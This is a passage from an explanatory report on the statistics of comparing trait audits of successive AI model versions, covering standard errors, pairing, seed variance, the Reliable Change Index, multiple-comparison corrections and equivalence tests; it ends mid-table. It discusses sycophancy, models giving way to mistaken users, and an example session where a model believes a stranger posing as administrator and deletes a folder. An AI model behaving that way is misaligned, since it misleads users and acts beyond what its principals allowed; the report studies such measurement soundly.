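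Averages are much steadier, because errors in individual verdicts partly cancel out. If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.01 on each transcript, an average over 400 transcripts has a judging error of 1.01 / √400, or about 0.05 points. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that score the use of software tools, one judge's overall result varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures. Small errors can still matter when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had its judge score 200 cases per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of model scores but similar to the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

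Rescoring can't reveal a consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, describes judges whose repeat scores agree closely but are wrong in a direction particular to each judge. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat scores, but each judge remained about as harsh or lenient as before. Messing adds that temperature zero can hide uncertainty. A judge that is almost as likely to give a 4 as a 5 may give a 5 every time, so the tester sees perfect agreement.

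The biases that Zhu and colleagues measured on MT-Bench differed between models, so they would not fully cancel out in a comparison. Gemini 3 Flash, as judge, scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 2.5 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B, while Qwen, as judge, scored itself slightly higher than Claude. Two versions from one family are probably more alike than these two models, so more of the bias should cancel out, but some may remain.

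### The standard error of one score

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, took standard formulas from statistics and set out how to apply them to tests of language models. The starting point is to treat the scenarios as a sample from a much larger set of possible scenarios. If a version faces n scenarios and runs each one K times, then

variance of the mean score = item variance / n + sampling variance / (n × K)

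The item variance measures how much the scenarios' long-run averages differ. The sampling variance measures how much the score for a single scenario varies between runs. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

As an invented example, suppose a version gives way to mistaken users in 20% of 400 scenarios, with an item variance of 0.10 and a sampling variance of 0.06. With one run per scenario, the variance of the mean is (0.10 + 0.06) / 400 = 0.0004, so the standard error is 0.02, or 2.0 percentage points. Running each scenario five times takes five times as many conversations but reduces the standard error by only about a sixth, to 1.67 points. More runs cannot bring it below 1.58 points, because the item term, 0.10 / 400, stays the same. With the same 2,000 conversations, a tester could run 2,000 different scenarios once each and get a standard error of 0.89 points.

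The item term belongs in the calculation when the claim is about situations like the ones tested, which is what people usually mean when they call a model sycophantic. It is not needed if the audit covers every request the model will face. For example, if a bank's chatbot will only ever face 400 standard requests and all of them are tested, the standard error is 1.22 points with one run and 0.55 with five. According to Messing, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, treats performance on a benchmark and performance beyond it as two separate quantities.

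Repeating an audit on the same scenarios measures only the variation from sampling the model's responses. If a tester runs the same 400 scenarios five times and reports the small spread in the averages as the margin of error, that margin applies only to those 400 scenarios and leaves out the variation that would come from choosing different ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, for calculating its confidence intervals from response sampling alone.

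The sampling variance includes variation in the investigator's path and the judge's inconsistency if each run has a new conversation and a new score. The item variance includes the effect of wording if every scenario has its own wording. But if the whole audit uses a single prompt template or a single judge, adding scenarios doesn't reduce the effect of that template or judge.

Messing's paper extends the formula to cover these shared choices. In his tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored them were 53% to 70% too small. Three judges scored 141 responses to safety prompts, and differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the mean. Differences in how they scored particular responses accounted for another 17%. The wording of their instructions made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied between judges, which accounted for a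 further 12%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgments.

Messing's larger error bars show how far the score might move with different judges and prompts. They would often be too wide for comparing two versions that share a judge, because part of the judge's effect cancels out.

### The standard error of a difference

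As an invented example, suppose the old version gives way in 20% of the 400 scenarios and the new version in 25%, with one run each. The standard error of this 5-point gap depends on how the analyst treats the scenarios.

The simplest method adds the two versions' variances, ignoring that both versions faced the same scenarios. The standard error is then the square root of 0.20 × 0.80 / 400 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 400, or 2.95 percentage points. Dividing the 5-point gap by this standard error gives z = 1.70, below the conventional cut-off of 1.96.

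A paired analysis takes the difference between the versions within each scenario and then averages the differences. Some scenarios tempt almost any model and others tempt hardly any, so the two versions' scores tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation:

SE² of the difference = SE² of old + SE² of new − 2 × correlation × SE of old × SE of new

If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, the standard error falls to 2.09 points and z rises to 2.40. This correlation means roughly that both versions give way in 55 scenarios, only the old one in 25, and only the new one in 45. The evidence for a change is the difference between 45 and 25. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, since it requires no extra data.

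Both calculations assume that the scenarios are independent, but audit designers often write them in groups, for example five requests to the same fictional pharmacy. If the new version handles the pharmacy badly, all five differences will tend to have the same sign, so they carry less information than five unrelated scenarios would. For equal groups, Miller's correction amounts to multiplying the variance by 1 + (group size − 1) × the correlation between differences within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, which raises the standard error to 2.80 points and lowers z to 1.79.

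The same data give z values on both sides of the cut-off, depending on the calculation. The last calculation is the right one if the scenarios come in groups, and here correcting for the grouping cancels most of the precision gained by pairing. The correction can be larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that it tripled the standard error of Anthropic models' scores, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

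Repeat runs help more with a paired difference than with a single score. Suppose again that the scenarios are independent, and that the item variances are 0.10 for the old version and 0.12 for the new, with sampling variances of 0.06 and 0.0675. Running every scenario five times on each version cuts the paired standard error by more than a third, from 2.09 to 1.34 points. Pairing has already removed most of the item variance, so most of the remaining variance is sampling noise, which repeat runs reduce. The analyst should average the five scores for each scenario first, because treating them as 2,000 independent answers would understate the standard error.

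Sida Wang also found, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, that sampling noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, he estimates that a simple unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over repeat runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and he did not correct for groups of related questions. It is not yet known whether trait audits follow the same pattern.

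Conversations led by an investigator diverge, so the analyst can pair them only by scenario, using the score for the whole session. This divergence also adds noise, which lowers the correlation between the versions' scores. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example above, the standard error before any correction for groups would be 2.64 points and z would be 1.90.

Running several sessions per scenario would help measure how much a score varies when the model has not changed. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about two per scenario. Its charts give a separate interval for each model, so they don't show how much pairing the scores by scenario would narrow the uncertainty about the difference between models.

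### Variation between training runs

All these calculations treat the weights as fixed, but training also involves chance. A random seed can determine the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model tries and so which are rewarded. If a developer followed the same recipe twice with different seeds, the two models would have different weights and perhaps different levels of sycophancy.

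To measure this, the developer has to train several models from the same recipe and audit each one. Suppose that five such models give way to mistaken users in 17%, 19%, 22%, 24% and 28% of the same 400 scenarios (invented figures). Their standard deviation is 4.3 points, much more than the sampling error of about 1.2 points calculated earlier. Two models picked at random from this recipe would typically differ by about 6 points, so a 5-point gap between two releases could easily appear even if the developer had not changed the recipe.

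Sida Wang examined pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed added nothing beyond the usual noise, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on nq, a question-answering test, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The effect of the seed therefore depends on the test, and these two results are little help in predicting how much scores for sycophancy or deference would vary.

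Adding scenarios doesn't reduce the variation between training seeds. As Sida Wang explains, random sampling affects each question separately, so its effects average out, but a training seed can shift the answers to many questions at once. In the formula for the variance of a mean score, the seed's effect would be an extra term that isn't divided by n or K.

An audit of one model can't show how much scores vary between training runs, and a release usually comes from a single run. This hardly matters to users, because they get these particular weights, and if the new version gives in to them more often, it is more sycophantic whatever the cause. But it matters a great deal to a developer trying to work out what caused the change. Suppose the developer added a new reward signal and sycophancy rose from 20% to 25%. The rise may be real for these weights, but another run with the same signal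 might have scored 19%. The developer could get some idea of whether the signal was responsible by repeating only the last stage of training, or by training several smaller models with and without the signal. Either would take less compute than repeating the full run.

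## How large must a shift be to count as real?

Psychotherapists have a similar problem. A patient's score on a depression questionnaire varies a little from week to week even when her depression stays the same, so her therapist needs to know how large a drop to treat as improvement. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed the Reliable Change Index, which divides the observed change by the amount of change that measurement error typically produces. It has become the most widely used index of individual change in clinical research, according to Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*.

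### The Reliable Change Index

The calculation starts with the error in a single score. Jacobson and Truax estimate it from the spread of scores in a group of patients and the test's reliability, which here means the correlation between two sittings of the same test:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

In their invented example, the standard deviation is 7.5 points and the reliability is 0.80, so the standard error of measurement is 7.5 × √0.20, or 3.35 points. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, and the variances of the two errors add. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(3.35² + 3.35²), or 4.74 points, which is √2 times the standard error of a single score.

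The patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5, where higher is better, so the index is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16. The usual cut-off is 1.96 in either direction, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean. A patient who had not changed would cross the cut-off about one time in twenty, so the therapist concludes from an index of 3.16 that this patient has changed.

The chance that an index above 1.96 reflects real change depends on how common real change is, so it is not necessarily 95%. If a thousand patients took the test twice and none had changed, about fifty would still cross the cut-off, and all fifty would be false alarms.

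Multiplying 1.96 by 4.74 gives a threshold of 9.3 points on the test. Rehabilitation researchers call this threshold the minimal detectable change. *The Dutch Lower Extremity Functional Scale was highly reliable, valid and responsive*, a study of a questionnaire for people with hip or knee osteoarthritis, calculates it with both 1.96 and 1.65, the cut-off for 90% confidence. Neuropsychologists also often use 1.65, because many regard 1.96 as very strict, according to *Reliable change and the reliable change index* (Blampied, 2022). Patients whose scores move by less than the threshold are classed as "indeterminate" rather than unchanged, because a real change may be too small for the test to detect.

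According to Blampied, the index assumes that each observed score is a true score plus a random error, and that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. It also assumes that the test measures the right trait and is sensitive to changes in it, and that competent testers give it under good conditions. The standard formula uses the same error estimate for both sittings. An audit of a model needs similar assumptions. If the judge model became harsher between two audits, the formula would count the resulting shift in scores as a change in the model under study.

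### Corrections and criticisms

People often do better on a memory test the second time because they have had practice. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting*, a study of patients who had an operation on a neck artery, corrects for this by subtracting the average change in a control group. If a patient gains 6 points and the controls gain 4 on average (invented figures), only 2 points count as the patient's own change. Whether a change counts as "reliable" also depends heavily on the cut-off. The study counts any index beyond 1.0 in either direction as reliable, which would flag about 32% of people who had not changed.

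Researchers have argued more about which reliability coefficient to use. Jacobson and Truax used the correlation between two sittings, but many later researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items agree in a single sitting. Alpha is more convenient because nobody has to take the test twice. It also tends to be higher than the correlation between sittings, which makes the estimated error too small and the threshold too low.

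Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues simulated the consequences in groups of 25 patients with normally distributed scores, none of whom had changed. The index flagged between 14% and 30% of them, depending on how strongly the items reflected the trait. The researchers expected about 5%, but their cut-off of 1.65 in both directions would flag 10% even with a correct standard error. They cite earlier simulations in which the false alarm rate fell to an acceptable level once the index used the correlation between sittings. Auditors would make the equivalent mistake if they rescored saved transcripts and treated the spread in those scores as the whole error, leaving out the variation between conversations.

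The simulation also tested a correction by Hageman and Arrindell, which accounts for the reliability of the differences themselves. When that reliability is low, the formula moves each patient's change towards the group's average change. The correction produced acceptable rates of false alarms, but it requires a group of patients who all had the same treatment, and a new model version has no such group.

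The index can also miss real change. In the same groups of 25, it missed between 58% and 79% of simulated patients when they improved by half a standard deviation. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, calls it highly insensitive to real change and says that researchers often miscalculate it. He thinks it is the best available method in only a few situations, and recommends alternatives when there are more than two measurements or when a missed change is as harmful as a false alarm. Both conditions often hold for models, since a developer can rerun an audit as often as its budget allows, and missing a rise in sycophancy may well be worse than investigating a false one.

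### A threshold for a whole audit

A developer can apply the same logic without a reliability coefficient by repeating the whole audit on one unchanged version. Suppose the sycophancy scores from these repeats have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points (the figures in this part are invented). Since the version doesn't change, the spread must come from measurement error, and 1.5 serves as the standard error of measurement. The difference between two audits then has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12 points, and the threshold is 1.96 × 2.12, or about 4.2 points.

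If the old version gives way to mistaken users in 20% of scenarios and the new version in 25%, the index is 5 / 2.12 = 2.36, and the rise counts as reliable. If the new version gives way in 23%, the index is 1.41, and the rise could easily be noise. Crossing the threshold means these two sets of weights probably differ, but it does not show that the training recipe caused the difference.

Each repeat needs new conversations and new judging to capture every source of error that affects the comparison. If both versions are tested on the same scenarios, the paired standard error from the previous section can replace the 2.12. The versions may also differ in how much their scores vary. If repeated audits of the new version have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference becomes √(1.5² + 2.5²), or 2.92, and the threshold rises to 5.7 points.

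More audits lower the threshold. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for both versions, auditing each three times lowers the threshold from 4.2 points to 2.4. Auditing the new version three times and the old version once lowers it only to 3.4, because the error in the old version's single score remains.

The standard deviation is itself an estimate, so thresholds based on a sample differ from one sample to the next, as *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* points out. This matters a lot when there are few repeats. If the figure of 1.5 comes from five audits, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution, which allows for this uncertainty. With five audits that number is 2.78 and the threshold becomes 5.9 points; with twenty, they are 2.09 and 4.4.

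An audit with a threshold of 4.2 points will also miss half of true rises of that size, because chance error pushes the observed rise above or below the true one equally often. It will detect a true rise of 3 points about 29% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rise has to be about 6 points.

### Changes hidden inside an average

Cacioli applied the index to successive model versions, using exam questions in place of patients. The data came from the ten runs of 2,000 questions described in the previous section. These were MMLU-Pro questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, each with ten answer options. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with its minor update, Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. A version's score on a question was the share of the ten runs in which it answered correctly.

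Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to 3. Most questions showed no reliable change, 79% in the Llama comparison and 72% in the Qwen one. But many of the rest got worse:

| Comparison | Gain in accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that deteriorated | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | 79% |
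| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72% |

The small gains in accuracy were the net result of hundreds of answers changing, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama 3.1 improved on its predecessor in law, psychology and economics but did worse in physics, while Qwen 3 did worse in law and better elsewhere.

In the Llama comparison, single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the questions they flagged had not reliably changed. The paper's abstract gives the 25% as the share of unchanged questions that were wrongly flagged, but that share was only about 5%.

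The study is a limited guide to audits because it measured accuracy rather than traits, and its models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also excluded more than half of the questions in the Llama comparison and two-thirds in the Qwen comparison from the detailed analysis, because scores at the very bottom or top left no room to see a change. Those scores help explain why so many questions showed no change.

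Some of the Llama counts also contradict each other. The percentages for the full benchmark imply that 426 questions reliably changed, but those for the 952 questions left after the exclusions imply 591, which is impossible for a subset. The full-benchmark figures are safer to use because they agree with the 425 changed questions in the single-answer comparison.

Cacioli estimated how many changes chance could produce by swapping the version labels at random 1,000 times and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting counts as a limit. For Qwen, the limit was 299 questions in each direction, so the 306 improvements were just above it and the 254 deteriorations were below. For Llama, the limit was 229. The paper reports that both counts exceeded it, but this relies on the higher, disputed figures. The full-benchmark figures give about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the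 limit.

The limits are almost exactly what we would get by keeping every changed question and tossing a coin for its direction. With 426 changed questions, this gives an average of 213 in each direction and a 95th percentile of about 230. With Qwen's 560, it gives 280 and about 299. If the swapping worked this way, it tested whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations and can't show whether the questions had changed at all, so the limits wouldn't be evidence that most of the changes were noise.

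A more serious problem is that the index used one standard error for every question in a comparison. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong show no random variation, so including them lowered the standard error, and a shift of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about 50% of the time even when the model hasn't changed. Only a gap of five or more, which has a probability of about 4%, would be rare enough to count. Cacioli reports that using separate standard errors for easy and hard questions produced even more reliable changes, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

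Many of the changes were still too large to dismiss. Of the questions that the index flagged, 71% in the Llama comparison and 84% in the Qwen comparison shifted by at least four answers in ten. Chance would produce a shift that large in at most about one in nine questions with no real change. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the finding that answers shifted in both directions probably holds.

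The new version tended to do better on questions the old version usually got wrong and worse on those the old version usually got right. Part of this is regression towards the middle, since a score near zero has little room to fall. A trait audit would show the same effect if a tester picked the scenarios in which the old version behaved worst. Some of those low scores would have been due to chance, so the new version would score better on them even if it behaved no differently overall.

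A flat average can hide opposite movements in a trait. Suppose two versions both give way to mistaken users in 20% of scenarios. Half of the scenarios are about historical facts, where the rate falls from 20% to 10%, and half are about drug doses, where it rises from 20% to 30%. The overall score doesn't change, but the new version is more dangerous for people asking about drug doses. A developer can look for this by scoring each topic separately. Each topic has fewer scenarios than the full test, so a shift within it must be larger to count as real, and the developer has more results to check for false alarms.

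### Many traits at once

Suppose an audit scores 30 traits, the new version is no different from the old one, and the errors in the 30 scores are independent. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each trait, the developer should expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Comparing the new version with three older ones takes 90 comparisons and raises the expected number of false alarms to 4.5. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) covers tests between every pair of models. For these four versions, that would mean six pairs and 180 comparisons.

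A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 30 traits, each one has to pass a test at the 0.17% level, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.14 and the threshold in our example from 4.2 to about 6.7 points. The chance of any false alarm across the audit is then at most 5%.

The correction reduces sensitivity. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, which raises the cut-off to 3.23 and roughly doubles the number of questions needed. The paper reports that every pair with a gap of 2 points or less was too close to separate. Among ten pairs with gaps of 2 to 5 points, the correction increased the number too close to separate from four to six.

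Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. The analyst sorts the traits by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 30, the next below 0.05 / 29, and so on, until one fails. Hochberg's method uses the same limits but starts from the largest p-value. The choice between such methods matters little in practice, judging by the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). With yes-or-no scores, Bonferroni's correction detected the real effect 21% of the time and Hochberg's method 22%.

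Whichever method the developer uses, the number of comparisons has to include those it leaves out of the report. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for comparing models, ranks nine models tested on the same 14,042 exam questions. The ranking shows only the eight gaps between neighbouring models, but the correction covers all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps, including one of 1.3 points, were not significant after correction. Similarly, a developer that scores several dozen traits and writes about the five most interesting changes has to count every trait it scored.

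#### False-discovery control

A developer that wants a list of traits to investigate may accept a few false alarms to miss fewer real changes. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged traits, rather than the chance of even one false alarm. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether models' preferences are consistent, uses the most common version, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the traits by p-value from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × rank / number of traits. The analyst then finds the last trait whose p-value is at or below its limit, and flags that trait and every trait before it.

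In this invented example, the audit has 30 traits, each difference has a standard error of 2.12 points, and six traits move by more than 4.2 points:

| Shift in points | p-value | Limit at this rank | No correction | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 6.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0033 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 6.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
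| 5.8 | 0.0063 | 0.0067 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| 5.2 | 0.0142 | 0.0083 | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| 4.6 | 0.0301 | 0.0100 | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

With this method, the limits for a trait become easier to meet when many other traits have clearly changed. When no trait has changed, it raises one or more false alarms in at most 5% of audits, as Bonferroni's correction does. The method suits a first search for changes, while Bonferroni's or Holm's method makes more sense for a specific claim that might block a release.

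False-discovery control can also help with traits that nobody has named in advance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model typically uses 20 pairs of responses from two models to generate a hypothesis about how the models differ. The researchers test each hypothesis on separate responses and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method across all the hypotheses. Separate responses are essential because a difference found in a small sample will usually look convincing in that same sample.

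#### Correlated traits and permutation tests

The figure of 79% assumes that errors in different trait scores are independent, which is unlikely when one judge model scores every trait from the same transcript. Suppose that in one session a stranger claims to be an administrator, and the model believes him, praises his judgement and deletes a folder for him. That session raises the scores for deference, sycophancy and risk appetite together. The judge may also form a bad general impression of the transcript and score it worse on every trait.

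Correlation between traits doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together. If the 30 traits were perfectly correlated, all 30 would give a false alarm in 5% of audits and none would in the other 95%. The average would still be 1.5, but the chance of at least one false alarm would be 5%, compared with 79% for independent traits. In real audits, the chance is somewhere in between. The Bonferroni correction is therefore still valid but stricter than necessary, and five related traits that all get worse are much weaker evidence of a real shift than five independent ones.

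A permutation test can account for the correlation between traits. If the two versions behave alike, it doesn't matter which of a scenario's two transcripts is labeled "old" and which "new". The analyst therefore swaps the labels at random in about half of the scenarios, keeping all 30 scores from each transcript together, then recalculates the 30 differences, divides each by its standard error, and records the largest, ignoring its sign. After several thousand rounds, the 95th percentile of these largest values becomes the cut-off for every trait. The more the traits move together, the further this cut-off falls below Bonferroni's 3.14. If scenarios come in groups, the analyst has to swap the labels for a whole group at once.

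Shuffling can also test an entire audit procedure. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examines audits that search for kinds of question on which a model makes more errors. The researchers shuffled the errors among the questions, so any pattern the audit then found had to be false. On LongBench v2, a test with long documents, the audit reported at least one pattern in 22.6% of shuffles. Checking each pattern on a second set of questions reduced this to 8.4%. The procedure also uses meaningless decoy labels for comparison. Increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 lowered the two rates to 9.8% and 3.7%.

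After correction for multiple comparisons, an audit can show that a model has changed overall without showing which trait changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of GPT-4.1 after a year, measuring how the amount of money the model would invest depended on people's sex, origin and education. The advantage of an elite education fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. It was 0.38 when the audit was repeated five weeks later, so the change over the year was about ten times the change over five weeks. This suggests that the measurement is fairly stable, although a single repeat could be close to the previous result by luck. But after Holm's correction, no single difference between groups had changed significantly in the main analysis. The evidence for change came from the overall pattern and from an analysis of individual responses.

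### Published thresholds

ISO 5725, an international standard for measurement methods, contains much the same threshold as the Reliable Change Index. Two results obtained with the same method under the same conditions should differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations 95% of the time (Bozonnet, 2022, *Estimating the repeatability limit*). The 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, rounded up, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points again gives 4.2. Each laboratory has to measure its own standard deviation. The part of the standard on practical use also covers how a laboratory can check that its results stay stable over time, according to BSI's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*.

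In the release comparisons described earlier, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how many points a trait score must move to count as a change. The ISO rule doesn't set a threshold for any particular trait either, though other developers or standards bodies may have done so.

A single threshold for the whole industry would be of little use. Blampied stresses that a questionnaire's measurement error depends on who takes it and under what conditions. An audit's error likewise depends on the scenarios, the judge and the version under test. A threshold of 4.2 points would be too strict for an audit with a standard deviation of 0.5 and far too lenient for one with a standard deviation of 3. A developer could instead publish the standard deviation from repeated audits of one version, the number of repeats and the number of traits it compared. Readers could then work out the threshold themselves.

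## When does a real shift matter, and when can "no change" be claimed?

A shift can pass the tests in the previous section and still be too small to matter. Suppose the old version of a model gives way to mistaken users in 20% of conversations and the new one in 20.5% (invented figures). With 400 conversations per version, the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. With 50,000 per version, z is 1.97 and the rise is statistically significant, because the standard error shrinks as the audit grows. But few developers would hold back a release over half a point. A small audit, on the other hand, can easily miss a rise that ought to stop a release.

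A developer can use the Reliable Change Index to test whether a score moved by more than measurement error, but how large a movement has to be to matter is a separate judgement.

### The minimal important difference

Medical researchers have called this threshold the minimal important difference since 1989. It is the smallest change in an outcome that a patient would consider important and that would justify changing her treatment. A drug might reliably lower pain by 1 point on a 100-point scale, but few patients would take it for such a small improvement.

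An anchor-based estimate compares changes in the score with an outside judgement, called the anchor. Researchers usually ask patients after treatment whether they feel better. If those who answer "slightly better" improved by 6 points on average and those who answer "about the same" improved by 2 (invented figures), the estimate is 4 points. Some researchers instead ask patients before treatment how much improvement would make the treatment worth having.

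A distribution-based estimate uses only the spread of the scores. Common rules set the threshold at half a standard deviation or at one standard error of measurement. This is convenient because nobody has to be surveyed, but critics have questioned why measurement error should affect importance. The objection is even stronger for audits. In the previous section's invented example, repeated audits of one version had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so under the second rule a shift of 1.5 points would count as important. If the developer ran enough extra sessions to halve that standard deviation, a shift of 0.75 points would count as important, although nothing had changed for users.

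Researchers can also ask a panel of experts for separate estimates of the threshold, show them the average, and let them revise until they agree. The different methods often produce very different thresholds, and the threshold may depend on the starting level. It plausibly does for traits too, because a rise from 1% to 6% makes a failure six times as common, while a rise from 40% to 45% makes it only an eighth more common.

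### Anchors for a trait

For a model's traits, the equivalent threshold is the smallest change of interest, meaning the smallest shift that would alter a decision. The developer has to set it before seeing the results.

The release decision is the easiest basis for setting the threshold for a shift that matters. Before the audit, the developer can ask the people who approve releases how large a rise in sycophancy would make them delay or retrain the model. Converting percentage points into numbers of users helps them answer. If a hypothetical million users a day insist on something false, each extra point means the model gives way to 10,000 more of them. The approvers might accept a rise of 2 points for historical dates but only a fraction of a point for drug doses.

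Another possible anchor is what users notice. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI-written chatbot reply. The replies had five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", and participants' sycophancy ratings rose with the level, as intended. A developer could have its judge model score the same replies and measure how many points separate one level from the next. It couldn't use the human ratings directly, because the AI judges in the study ranked the levels in the same order but used the rating scale differently.

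But user approval is a poor anchor. In the same study, trust and perceived competence were highest at intermediate levels of sycophancy, so a rise in sycophancy can make users more or less satisfied depending on where it starts. Satisfaction can also rise as harm does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it than those who used a non-sycophantic one, but trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly.

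#### Evidence of effects on users

No published study seems to link the shift between two released versions to an effect on users. The closest experiment, in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), measured both a chatbot's sycophancy and what people did after using it. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, then made the decision after no chat, a chat with a standard model, or a chat with the same model prompted to be more sycophantic.

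The standard model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. With the sycophantic prompt, the gap was 59 points. Compared with no chat, the standard model brought the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version did this significantly less, and its result was not significantly different from no chat.

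Suppose the extra 30 points of sycophancy cancelled the whole 0.22, and each point contributed equally. A 5-point rise would then move choices by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Neither assumption is secure, because the experiment tested only two levels of sycophancy and the prompt also made the model more flattering and agreeable. The measure also differs from giving way on facts, so a developer couldn't apply the 0.04 to the mistaken-user test.

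Expert judgement may also be unreliable as an anchor. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effects of AI advice in these tasks, and 82% expected it to push people further apart. Only 2.4% correctly predicted both that the standard model would bring people closer together and that more sycophancy would work against this.

Other experiments compare chatbots that differ widely in sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a chatbot with low sycophancy corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs than one with high sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults assigned to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. These experiments can show that sycophancy has an effect, but not how much each additional point on a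 sycophancy audit matters.

That would require researchers to set one model to several strengths of a trait, then audit it and measure its effect on users at each strength. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used part of this design for a different trait, how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. The researchers varied this trait with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that they could amplify or reverse, and plotted people's preferences against the vector's strength.

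In an invented example for sycophancy, four settings of a model score 20%, 25%, 30% and 40% on the mistaken-user test, and the share of users who end up believing a wrong drug dose is 4.0%, 4.2%, 5.0% and 8.0%. If the current version scores 20% and the developer won't accept an increase of more than half a percentage point in wrong beliefs, the smallest change of interest is between 5 and 10 points. If the current version scores 30%, the smallest change of interest is probably much smaller, because the harm rises faster from there.

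### Showing that a trait has not changed

Suppose a model gives way in 20% of 40 scenarios and its successor in 30% (invented figures). Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 9.6 points, so the rise isn't statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 26. A developer could truthfully report "no significant change" even if the true rate had doubled. A small enough audit could produce the same result for almost any trait.

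An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst assumes that the versions differ by at least the margin, the smallest change of interest, and claims equivalence only if the data rule this out. With a margin of 5 points, she tests whether the true difference is below +5 and, separately, whether it is above −5, each at the 5% level. Both tests must succeed, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end. The true difference can't be above +5 and below −5 at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%.

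Suppose the new version scores 1 point higher. If the standard error is 2, the interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 2, or −2.3 to 4.3, and the versions are equivalent. If the standard error is 3, the interval is −3.9 to 5.9, and the result is inconclusive. The 1-point shift isn't significant in either case.

The table gives these two results and three others, all invented, with the same margin of 5 points.

| Observed shift | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant at the 5% level? | Conclusion |
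|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | Equivalent |
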